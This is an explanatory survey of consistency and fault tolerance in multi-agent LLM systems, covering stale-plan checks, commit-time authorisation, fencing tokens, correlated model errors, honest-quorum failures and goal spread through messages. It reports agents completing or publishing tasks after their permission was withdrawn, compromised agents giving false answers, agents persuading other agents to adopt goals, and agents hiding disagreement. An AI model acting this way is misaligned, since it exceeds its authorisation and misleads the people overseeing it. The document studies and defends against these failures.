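An agent that takes over a plan may know all the latest facts but not which ones the plan's author used. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) illustrates this with a shipping order. A planning agent reads requirement *r₃* and stores plan *p₃*, which is to ship the order. A cancellation then creates requirement *r₄*, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest plan, *p₃*, and the latest requirement, *r₄*, and ships the cancelled order.

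A check on freshness would find nothing wrong, because both records are the latest of their kind. Chen and colleagues' system, PlanFence, therefore compares three versions of each fact *x* that the action depends on:

- *F(x)*, the version on which the plan is based;
- *C(x)*, the version that the acting agent holds;
- *H(x)*, the current version held by the fact's *owner*, the only agent that may change it.

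A freshness check requires only *C(x) = H(x)*, while PlanFence requires *F(x) = C(x) = H(x)*. In the shipping example, *C* and *H* are both *r₄* but *F* is *r₃*, so the plan fails PlanFence's check even though it passes the freshness check.

The check works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent stores a plan, ordinary code attaches links to the exact records that the agent received as input.
2. Before an important action, PlanFence follows these links back to the facts that the application has listed as relevant. If the plan is based on a review, and the review on *r₃*, it follows both links and finds *r₃*.
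3. It asks the owner of each fact for the current version.
4. If all three versions match, the action goes ahead.
5. If they don't, PlanFence fetches any current record that the agent lacks and asks for a new plan, which it checks in the same way.
6. If the new plan fails too, PlanFence blocks the action. It also blocks if a record is missing, an owner doesn't answer, or the links lead to two different versions of the same fact.

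The application has to specify which actions need a check and which facts matter for each action, but the model doesn't have to retain or explain the basis for the plan.

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check. In 25 of them, the acting agent had both the new requirement and the old plan. It followed the old plan and took the wrong action in 15 of these, and acted correctly in the other ten. They then tested PlanFence in 30 live workflows covering reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. Each had five agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the requirement changed once between planning and action.

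| Check before the action | Workflows completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Freshness only | 0 of 30 |
| Plan's inputs, using one shared store | 30 of 30 |
| Plan's inputs, using PlanFence | 30 of 30 |

The freshness check was at a disadvantage here because the agent received the new requirement only after choosing its action. In a later test, the agent received it beforehand and chose correctly in 28 of 30 workflows. All 30 still failed because an auditing agent later in the workflow was using the old requirement and undid the correct action. PlanFence again completed all 30, partly because it passes the checked facts on to the auditor.

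Another test shows that the links between a plan and the information it was based on matter more than the checking method. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that compares the versions of information an agent has read with the current ones before accepting a change. After a handover, the system caught none of 30 outdated plans, because the new agent had read only the new requirement. When Chen and colleagues also gave the system the versions used by the plan's author, it caught all 30.

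Letting an agent replan only once can stop its work entirely if the facts its plan depends on keep changing. Chen and colleagues simulated replanning that took two seconds while the requirement changed twice a second on average, and PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When unrelated facts changed at the same rate, it blocked none. In a small live test, the requirement changed while the model was writing its new plan, and PlanFence blocked all nine attempts.

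### Announcing changes or checking before acting

An owner could instead announce every change to all the other agents, so that they know the current version before they act. A notice can also save work, as in *CoAgent* (2026), where an agent that learns of a change rewrites only the affected part of its plan.

Which method needs less traffic depends on how often facts change. Suppose there are *N* agents and *ρ* changes for each important action. Each change requires *N* − 1 announcements, costing *c* each. A check has to ask about *d* facts, at a cost of *q* for each question and answer. The two costs per action are roughly

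announcing: *ρ*(*N* − 1)*c*,  checking: *νdq*,

where *ν* is the number of times the agent has to run the check. Checking is therefore cheaper when

*ρ* > *νdq* / ((*N* − 1)*c*).

Suppose there are five agents, one relevant fact and one check, and a query uses twice as much traffic as an announcement. The threshold is then 2/4 = 0.5, so checking needs less traffic than announcing if there is more than one change for every two actions.

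Chen and colleagues measured the delays by replaying recorded decisions over an emulated mobile network that used delays from a real AT&T 4G connection. The times exclude the time taken by the model itself, which was about 600 milliseconds per call in the live workflows.

| Changes per action | Delay when announcing (ms) | Delay when checking (ms) | Data when announcing (KiB) | Data when checking (KiB) |
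|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 | 143 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 187 | 237 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 403 | 231 | 23.5 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 1,196 | 227 | 65.8 | 8.1 |

Checking takes about the same time no matter how often a fact has changed, because the agent asks only for the latest version. But it has to ask even if nothing has changed, so announcing is faster when changes are rare. The pattern was similar with delays from T-Mobile and Verizon. Chen and colleagues suggest announcing when there is at most one change per action and checking otherwise. Machine-learning models trained to choose between the methods did not consistently beat this rule under new conditions.

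Checking only the relevant facts also reduces data use. With 128 shared facts, checking all of them took 81.7 KiB per action, while checking the one relevant fact took 8.1 KiB. In a smaller system with eight facts, there was no saving when an action depended on all of them.

### When the owner can't be reached

During a partition, an agent that relies on announcements receives none, just as it would if nothing had changed, so it may carry out an outdated plan. An agent that uses PlanFence blocks the action because it gets no answer from the owner. This gives up availability to preserve consistency, since under the CAP theorem a system can't guarantee both during a partition.

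In the hospital, a robot cut off from the computer that owns the doctors' orders would deliver none of them, valid or cancelled. An action that depends on several owners is even more likely to stall. If it depends on five, each independently reachable 95% of the time, the check can finish only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Chen and colleagues never cut off an owner in their replays to see how much work would pile up during a long outage. They counted a request as failed after ten seconds. A blocked agent still needs a fallback, like any agent that has lost contact.

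A designer can reduce the problem by placing each owner close to where agents will act on its information. If a computer in each ward owns the orders for that ward's patients, a robot there can check them while the link to the other wing is down. But a doctor in the other wing can't cancel an order until the link returns. The designer also has to assign the owners in advance, because PlanFence was not designed or tested for moving ownership between agents.

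### Limits on how old information may be

A group can let agents use slightly old information, as long as there is a limit on how old it can be. This is called *bounded staleness*. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes it for language-model agents that share documents.

Parakhin's method mainly aims to save tokens. Sending an 8,192-token document to five agents at each of 50 steps uses about two million tokens, even if the document never changes. The method, borrowed from the way processors manage their local copies of memory, lets each agent keep its own copy. When the document changes, a central authority marks the copies as invalid, and each agent fetches a new one only when it next needs it. In simulations without real models, this saved 84% to 95% of the tokens.

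A limit, *K*, then sets how far a copy may fall behind. Parakhin defines it in one place as the number of steps an agent may take with an old copy, and in another as the number of changes it may have missed. The difference matters during a partition because a cut-off agent can count its own steps and stop after *K*, but it can't count changes it never hears about.

The published specification doesn't enforce the limit in steps either. Reading a copy increases a counter, but nothing stops the agent when the counter passes the limit. Parakhin reports that a model checker, a program that searches for rule violations, found none with *K* = 3. But under the printed specification, an agent could break the limit by reading its copy five times in a row at the start. The method also assumes that the central authority never crashes or gets cut off.

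Bounded staleness suits facts that change gradually, such as a robot's position. The recorded position can be off by no more than the distance the robot could have moved since the last update. The error in a doctor's order has no such limit, because a cancellation makes the order completely wrong at once. In Chen and colleagues' replays with four changes per action, announcing changes every second step led to outdated actions in 42 of 330 cases (13%), while announcing them every sixteenth step led to outdated actions in 291 (88%).

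### Permissions withdrawn after a check

Even a check just before an action leaves a short gap in which the information can change. PlanFence allowed 252 actions in Chen and colleagues' tests with continuing changes. In one, a fact changed about 9 milliseconds after the owner's answer arrived, before the action took effect. The gap can be much longer for permissions, because an agent may receive an approval, spend several minutes preparing the work, and act without checking the approval again.

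Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorisation* to close this gap. The service that carries out the action, such as a database, checks the permission and makes the change in a single indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the permission in between. It checks that:

- the approval is still valid and covers this exact action;
- the facts that the approval depended on have not changed;
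- any work that had to come first is finished;
- nobody has cancelled the task.

Before a service accepts a change, it has to find a single approval that meets all the conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. The first approval is still valid, and the second is for the current version. A service that checks validity and version separately could accept the change, although nobody currently approves changing version 8.

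Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when an approval, or something it depends on, changes during a task. The prompts told agents to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Agents received no notice in one version, received one in another, and could look up the current status in a third. The table shows how often they completed the task without valid permission when the service itself didn't check for it.

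| Model | No notice | Notice | Status available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.)

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked up the status without being prompted. A notice can't reach agents across a network partition, so the service has to enforce the rule even if the agents are well behaved. When the service enforced it, none of the unauthorised changes went through.

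In a programming test, agents fixed bugs and asked to publish the result after someone had withdrawn their permission without telling them. Without a permission check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 runs. With a check, they never published, and in 11 of the 12 runs they used a separately approved test site instead, as their instructions suggested.

Checking an approval and making the change in one indivisible step is harder when different services handle each. The approval service can instead issue a *reservation*, which allows one exact action, works only once and soon expires. If the reservation lasts *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the action can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation is issued. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, the action could still happen up to 10.2 seconds after the approval is withdrawn.

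The length of a reservation involves the same trade-off as the length of a lease. Very short reservations can also expire before an agent can use them. In one test with 16 workers sharing one program, almost no actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit. Santos-Grueiro did not test what happens when the approval service is unavailable, but an agent that can't get a new reservation has to wait.

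### Numbered locks

A lock that expires works like a lease, so an honest agent can accidentally keep working after it ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that pauses because its computer is short of memory and resumes after its lock has expired and another program has taken over the task.

The solution is to give each new holder of the lock a higher number, which the holder includes in every request. The resource stores the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. Mike Burrows described this method in 2006 for a lock service called Chubby. Programmers call the number a *fencing token* because it fences off the previous holder.

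Suppose agent 3 has lock number 33 for the medicine job and loses contact. After the lock expires, agent 5 gets number 34 and takes the dose from the cabinet. If agent 3 then arrives with number 33, the cabinet stays shut. The cabinet doesn't need an accurate clock, or even a connection to the computer that issues the locks.

But if agent 3 reaches the cabinet first, the cabinet has not yet received number 34, so both agents get a dose. Neither an expired lease nor a new lock number shows whether the old holder had already done the job. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore never treats a new lock number as evidence that the previous holder did nothing. The cabinet also has to record which doses it has handed out.

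Numbered locks protect only resources that check the numbers. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that issues numbered locks to agents but doesn't check the numbers when an agent writes to storage, so an agent that held an earlier lock can still overwrite newer data.

Expiring locks have long been controversial. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, questioned the safety of Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended it. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, they disagreed mainly about whether Redlock's timing checks were reliable enough. Both sides agreed that numbered locks offer stronger protection if the resource supports them.

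### Dishonest owners and missing records

PlanFence and commit-time authorisation both assume that the agents or services they query are honest. If compromised agent 4 owned the doctor's order, it could tell agent 5 that the cancelled delivery still stands. All three versions would then match and the check would pass, even if agent 4 had signed its answer. As with leases, the seven hospital robots could require five signatures on every answer, but then no check could succeed in the clean split.

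The checks also depend on complete records of the facts each plan relied on. If a plan relied on a note about a patient's allergy but the code didn't record the link, the checks would miss a later change to the note. In the 30 workflows that Chen and colleagues ran without a check, the plans mentioned the requirement in their text but contained no link to its record, so PlanFence could not have checked them. The code can't tell which facts the model used, so it is safest to record and check everything the model received. This causes some unnecessary replanning and requires the agent to reach more owners.

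A plan based entirely on current facts can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues replayed 30 recorded decisions without changing any facts. Two of the decisions were mistakes by the model, and PlanFence let both through.

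## Which assumptions fail when the members are AI models?

PlanFence can't detect a model's mistake when the facts are current, and classical fault tolerance has a similar gap. It assumes that at most *f* members are faulty and that the rest work properly. Most of the results so far also depend on correct members staying correct. Groups of AI models can violate all three assumptions.

Much of the theory carries over. A partition stops a language model's messages just as it stops a robot's, and extra members protect a group against accidents that strike one agent at a time. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each language-model agent in a group a fixed chance of producing a random answer in every round. On chess questions, groups stayed much more accurate than single agents as that chance rose, and more agents and more links generally helped. But the agents in this experiment failed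 independently of one another, which real models often don't do.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose seven agents each judge whether a delivery is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are wrong at once is

Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0027,

where *k* runs from 4 to 7 and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of seven. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.27% of the time.

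Suppose the agents are copies of one model, and half of each agent's 10% error rate comes from a cause that affects all seven at once, such as a misleading sentence in the order they all read. All seven are then wrong together in 5% of cases, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 5%, roughly 18 times higher than if their errors were independent. Requiring a larger quorum would not prevent these shared errors.

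| Agents wrong at once | Independent errors | Half from a shared cause | Some questions harder than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 0.27% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| At least 5 | 0.02% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| All 7 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 1.6% |

Each agent is wrong 10% of the time in all three columns. In the third column, harder questions raise all seven agents' error rates together, but no single event makes them all fail at once. (The shared error rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/9 and 1.) In the second and third columns, any two agents have an error correlation of 0.47, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always wrong together. The correlation between pairs therefore doesn't determine how often a majority, or the whole group, will fail.

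Real models can be about this strongly correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from different families were only slightly less correlated than models from the same family (0.46 against 0.53 on the mix, and 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder benchmark). In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

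*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily make errors less correlated. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

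*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rough formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average error correlation. Seven agents with a correlation of 0.47 count as about 1.8 independent votes, and no number of further copies would raise that above 2.1. As in a Sybil attack, the group has more names than independent voices. The study also tried giving copies of a model different strategies for solving competition problems, but this did not produce the hoped-for improvement.

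Mixed groups can still be worthwhile. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of committees of different models had low enough correlation for majority voting to help. Chen also found that, among groups of equal quality, one with less correlated errors did better. But a designer has to measure the correlation on the specific task, because using different brands doesn't guarantee that it is low.

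A partition can itself cause many agents to make the same error. If a cancellation never reaches the second wing, every agent there has the same outdated order, and using seven different models won't help them notice.

### An honest quorum for a wrong decision

A group can approve something harmful even when nobody attacks the group, every message arrives and every member follows the rules. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which AI agents vote on changes to a computer system. Someone asks for a read-only program to be allowed to change a live system. Every agent receives the same evidence, signs one vote and replies on time. A quorum approves the request, even though the change crosses a boundary meant to isolate part of the system.

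He and Yu call this kind of misjudgement an *epistemic fault*. An "honest" member here is one that follows the voting protocol, even if its judgement is wrong. Classical protocols can also require a decision to pass a validity test, but they assume that every correct member can run the test and get the same answer. AI members have to rely on judgement instead, and several can make the same mistake.

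Counting votes can't show whether a group is wrong, because right and wrong groups can produce exactly the same signed votes. He and Yu prove that a guarantee needs something besides the votes: a program that can check the decision, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a known limit on how many honest members will approve the same bad step. Adding copies of one model provides none of these. If a shared cause makes a quorum of copies approve a bad step in 1% of cases, the group's failure rate stays at 1% or more no matter how many copies join.

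Their proposal keeps the usual limit *f* on Byzantine members and adds two limits for honest ones:

- *e*: how many honest members may approve the same invalid step;
- *u*: how many honest members may fail to support a valid step, because they wrongly reject it, abstain or answer too late.

Each limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. A quorum of *q* out of *n* members then has to meet three conditions:

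- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that an invalid step can't pass;
- 2*q* − *n* > *f*, so that two conflicting steps can't both pass;
- *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid step can pass.

If honest members never misjudge, *e* and *u* are zero and the conditions reduce to the classical 3*f* + 1. He and Yu also work through an invented example with seven members and *f* = 1. They assume *e* = 5 and *u* = 2 for seven copies of one model. Blocking invalid steps then takes a quorum of seven, but valid steps can pass only with a quorum of four or fewer, so no quorum size works. They assume *e* = 2 and *u* = 1 for a mixed group, and a quorum of five then meets all three conditions.

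The hospital has less room for error because it has to tolerate two compromised agents. Its quorum must be five, which leaves *u* = 0, so if a single honest agent wrongly rejects a valid delivery, the compromised pair can block it by staying silent. To allow for one such mistake, the hospital needs nine agents and a quorum of six.

He and Yu propose estimating the limits by testing the exact group of models on tasks with known answers before the group starts work. The results expire after about 30 days, or sooner if a model, prompt, tool or source of evidence changes. The group then uses a stricter quorum or asks a human.

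They have not yet tried this on real models, and rare failures would be hard to rule out. Even if a group approved no invalid requests in 500 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. An attacker could also look for unusual requests that the tests didn't cover.

### Messages that change their reader

The classical conditions usually treat the compromised members as a fixed set. A false position report can mislead a robot running W-MSR, but it can't turn that robot into an attacker. Language models receive both instructions and messages from other agents as text, so a message can change an agent's goals and the messages it sends.

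*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured how ideas and goals spread when agents that adopt them pass them on in ordinary messages. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them started out trying to win over the rest. How often that agent succeeded depended heavily on the model. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and stronger models were more resistant, with some exceptions. Ideas also spread less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which would have had to pass the idea on to the rest.

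A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. In tests with pairs of agents, the warned agent often persuaded the other to drop the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They also found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence of very successful spread.

Even limited spread can invalidate a proof that assumes a fixed *f*. The seven hospital agents can tolerate two compromised members, so persuading a third would exceed the limit. But if ordinary code sends the votes, a persuaded model adds to what He and Yu call *e*, not to *f*.

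The spread of errors also complicates the advice to give agents many links. W-MSR needs a well-connected network, but each link can carry errors as well as corrections. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gave one of six agents a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the claim, on average | Share of neighbours that adopted it |
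|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

Each neighbour was equally likely to adopt the claim however many links there were, so adding links only exposed more agents to it. The agents, all running Grok 4.3, had been told how reliable each source was, and they followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore shows how additional links spread an error, but not how readily agents accept false claims in practice.

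Niu and colleagues also calculate when a network can be both accurate and safe from spreading errors. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each needs 16 links for a local majority vote to reach 90% accuracy. If agents adopt one in three of the false claims they receive, errors die out as long as each agent has fewer than 25 links. If they adopt two in three, each agent must have fewer than 13 links for errors to die out, so no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each link carries a fixed amount of communication. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount among its links, adding links doesn't make it easier for errors to spread.

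A partition limits the spread of a harmful idea, but it also blocks correction. If agent 7 wins over agents 5 and 6 in the second wing, the first wing is safe until the link returns, but no agent there, even one that was warned, can correct them in the meantime. Neither study tested this case. A cautious design would put the warning in every agent's instructions beforehand and, when contact returns, have agents check messages from the other wing before acting on them.

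Filtering messages for suspicious text offers only partial protection. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that agents' beliefs often changed without any sign in the wording of their messages. The experiments used only five networks of 18 to 42 agents, but they suggest that operators should also ask agents the same questions at intervals and record whose messages each agent has read.

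### Choosing between texts

A filter for plans or texts needs a judge to score them, as in Self-Anchored Consensus, and the judge may be wrong or dishonest.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others evaluate them. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50% for a simple majority vote. But the comparison favoured DecentLLMs because it assumed that the votes would accept a middling answer instead of the best one. With three to six dishonest evaluators, some honest answers scored lower than a dishonest one.

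Honest judges can also make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Letting the judges debate did not help.

It can even be hard to tell whether two proposals are the same. He and Yu describe two access rules that grant the same permission but list their parts in a different order. A program that compares the exact text treats them as different, so the votes split and neither passes. The opposite error is more dangerous. Two agents may interpret the same wildcard (a symbol that stands for any file name) differently, and the program then counts their votes together although they approved different permissions. Having all agents vote on one exact text prevents split votes, but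 they still have to interpret it the same way.

### The cost of making everyone agree

Pressure to agree can remove the information that would have corrected a group's mistake. Suppose six hospital agents think a dose is safe, but agent 2 has noticed that the patient is allergic to it. If agent 2 goes along with the majority, the group agrees on a dose that harms the patient.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. Three rates matter:

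- *c*: how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway;
- *a*: how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately too;
- *γ*: how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting changes in the wrong direction.

When almost everyone is wrong, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by about

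1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

It grows only if this number is greater than 1, which requires *c* to be below *c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, *c\** is about 0.55, so the group can recover if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

In tests with nine models, agents told to value cohesion hid their disagreement more often, and their groups gained less from discussion. Instructions to answer honestly had the opposite effect, but they weren't always enough. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hid their disagreement less but adopted the majority's view more readily in private. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o mini, because the others' public answers already matched their private ones.

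An agent that gives in may also keep traces of its first view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the premise behind the original answer was still detectable in some of those agents. A unanimous vote can therefore overstate how far the agents agree.

Giving copies of one model different roles doesn't necessarily produce real disagreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that agents representing different interests in a policy debate tended towards an artificial consensus when they all ran the same model. Using a different model for each role reduced this considerably.

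When a question has no single right answer, a split vote may be the most useful result. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue that a case should go to a human when agents describe it in similar ways but reach different conclusions, since they probably weigh values differently. They tested this on 600 items from a collection of possible hate speech, using five agents that ran the same model with different instructions. Human reviewers disagreed most about the items the method would send to a human, but almost as much about items on which the agents differed in both reasoning and conclusions. Of the items flagged as contested because the agents disagreed, 40% were ones that humans strongly disagreed about, compared with 33% of randomly selected items. The method is therefore a weak guide to which cases need a human.

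A group can't let every objection stop it, because a compromised agent could then block everything. The group could instead treat an objection as a reason to check something specific. If agent 2 objects that the patient has an allergy, ordinary code can check the patient's record before the cabinet opens, and agent 2's vote still counts only once.

### Logging, restoring and checking

Software agents also have advantages that the classical theory doesn't use. An operator can record every message, return an agent to an earlier state, replace its model, or make it submit work that a program can test.

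Records help only if an agent or person acts on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

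Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers, fixed task requirements and fresh checks of the facts could have caught most of the errors. They did not rerun the tasks with these controls, and a language model made the assessments.

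Restoring an agent doesn't undo what it has done in the world, and a restored agent may repeat a payment. It can also pick up an unwanted goal again from its files if the operator clears only its conversation.

An outside check on the work is the strongest remedy for shared errors. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A reliable check could identify the correct answer even when 14 models were wrong, whereas a majority vote would miss it. Such checks include running tests on a computer program and comparing an answer with the doctor's signed order. However, an automated check covers only what its designer thought to include, and many legal or medical judgements have no such test.

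### What holds when ordinary code runs the protocol

Berdoz and colleagues found that models often fail to finish an agreement protocol when they run it from a prompt. If ordinary code runs the protocol and the models only propose and vote, several classical guarantees still hold even when the models are wrong.

| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No two conflicting decisions | an attacker controls the code or signing keys of at most *f* members |
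| Filtered numbers stay within the honest range | each agent has at most *F* compromised neighbours |
| Merged records end up the same | all updates eventually arrive |
| Expired leases and old lock numbers stop working | the resource checks them |
| Valid proposals eventually pass | the network becomes stable and enough honest models approve |
| Approved proposals are right | the models judge well, or an outside check catches their mistakes |

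As He and Yu point out, the first guarantee doesn't depend on the models' judgement. Even if all seven models relied on the same false report, the group couldn't approve two different plans for the same dose. But it could approve one wrong plan, and a filter could accept an unsafe speed if every honest model overestimated the safe speed.

Progress also depends on patient time limits, because a limit suited to ordinary programs would count many slow model votes as missing.

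The impossibility results also hold when the members are AI models. A more capable model may be better at guessing whether agent 3 has delivered the medicine, but the group must still choose between waiting and risking a second dose.
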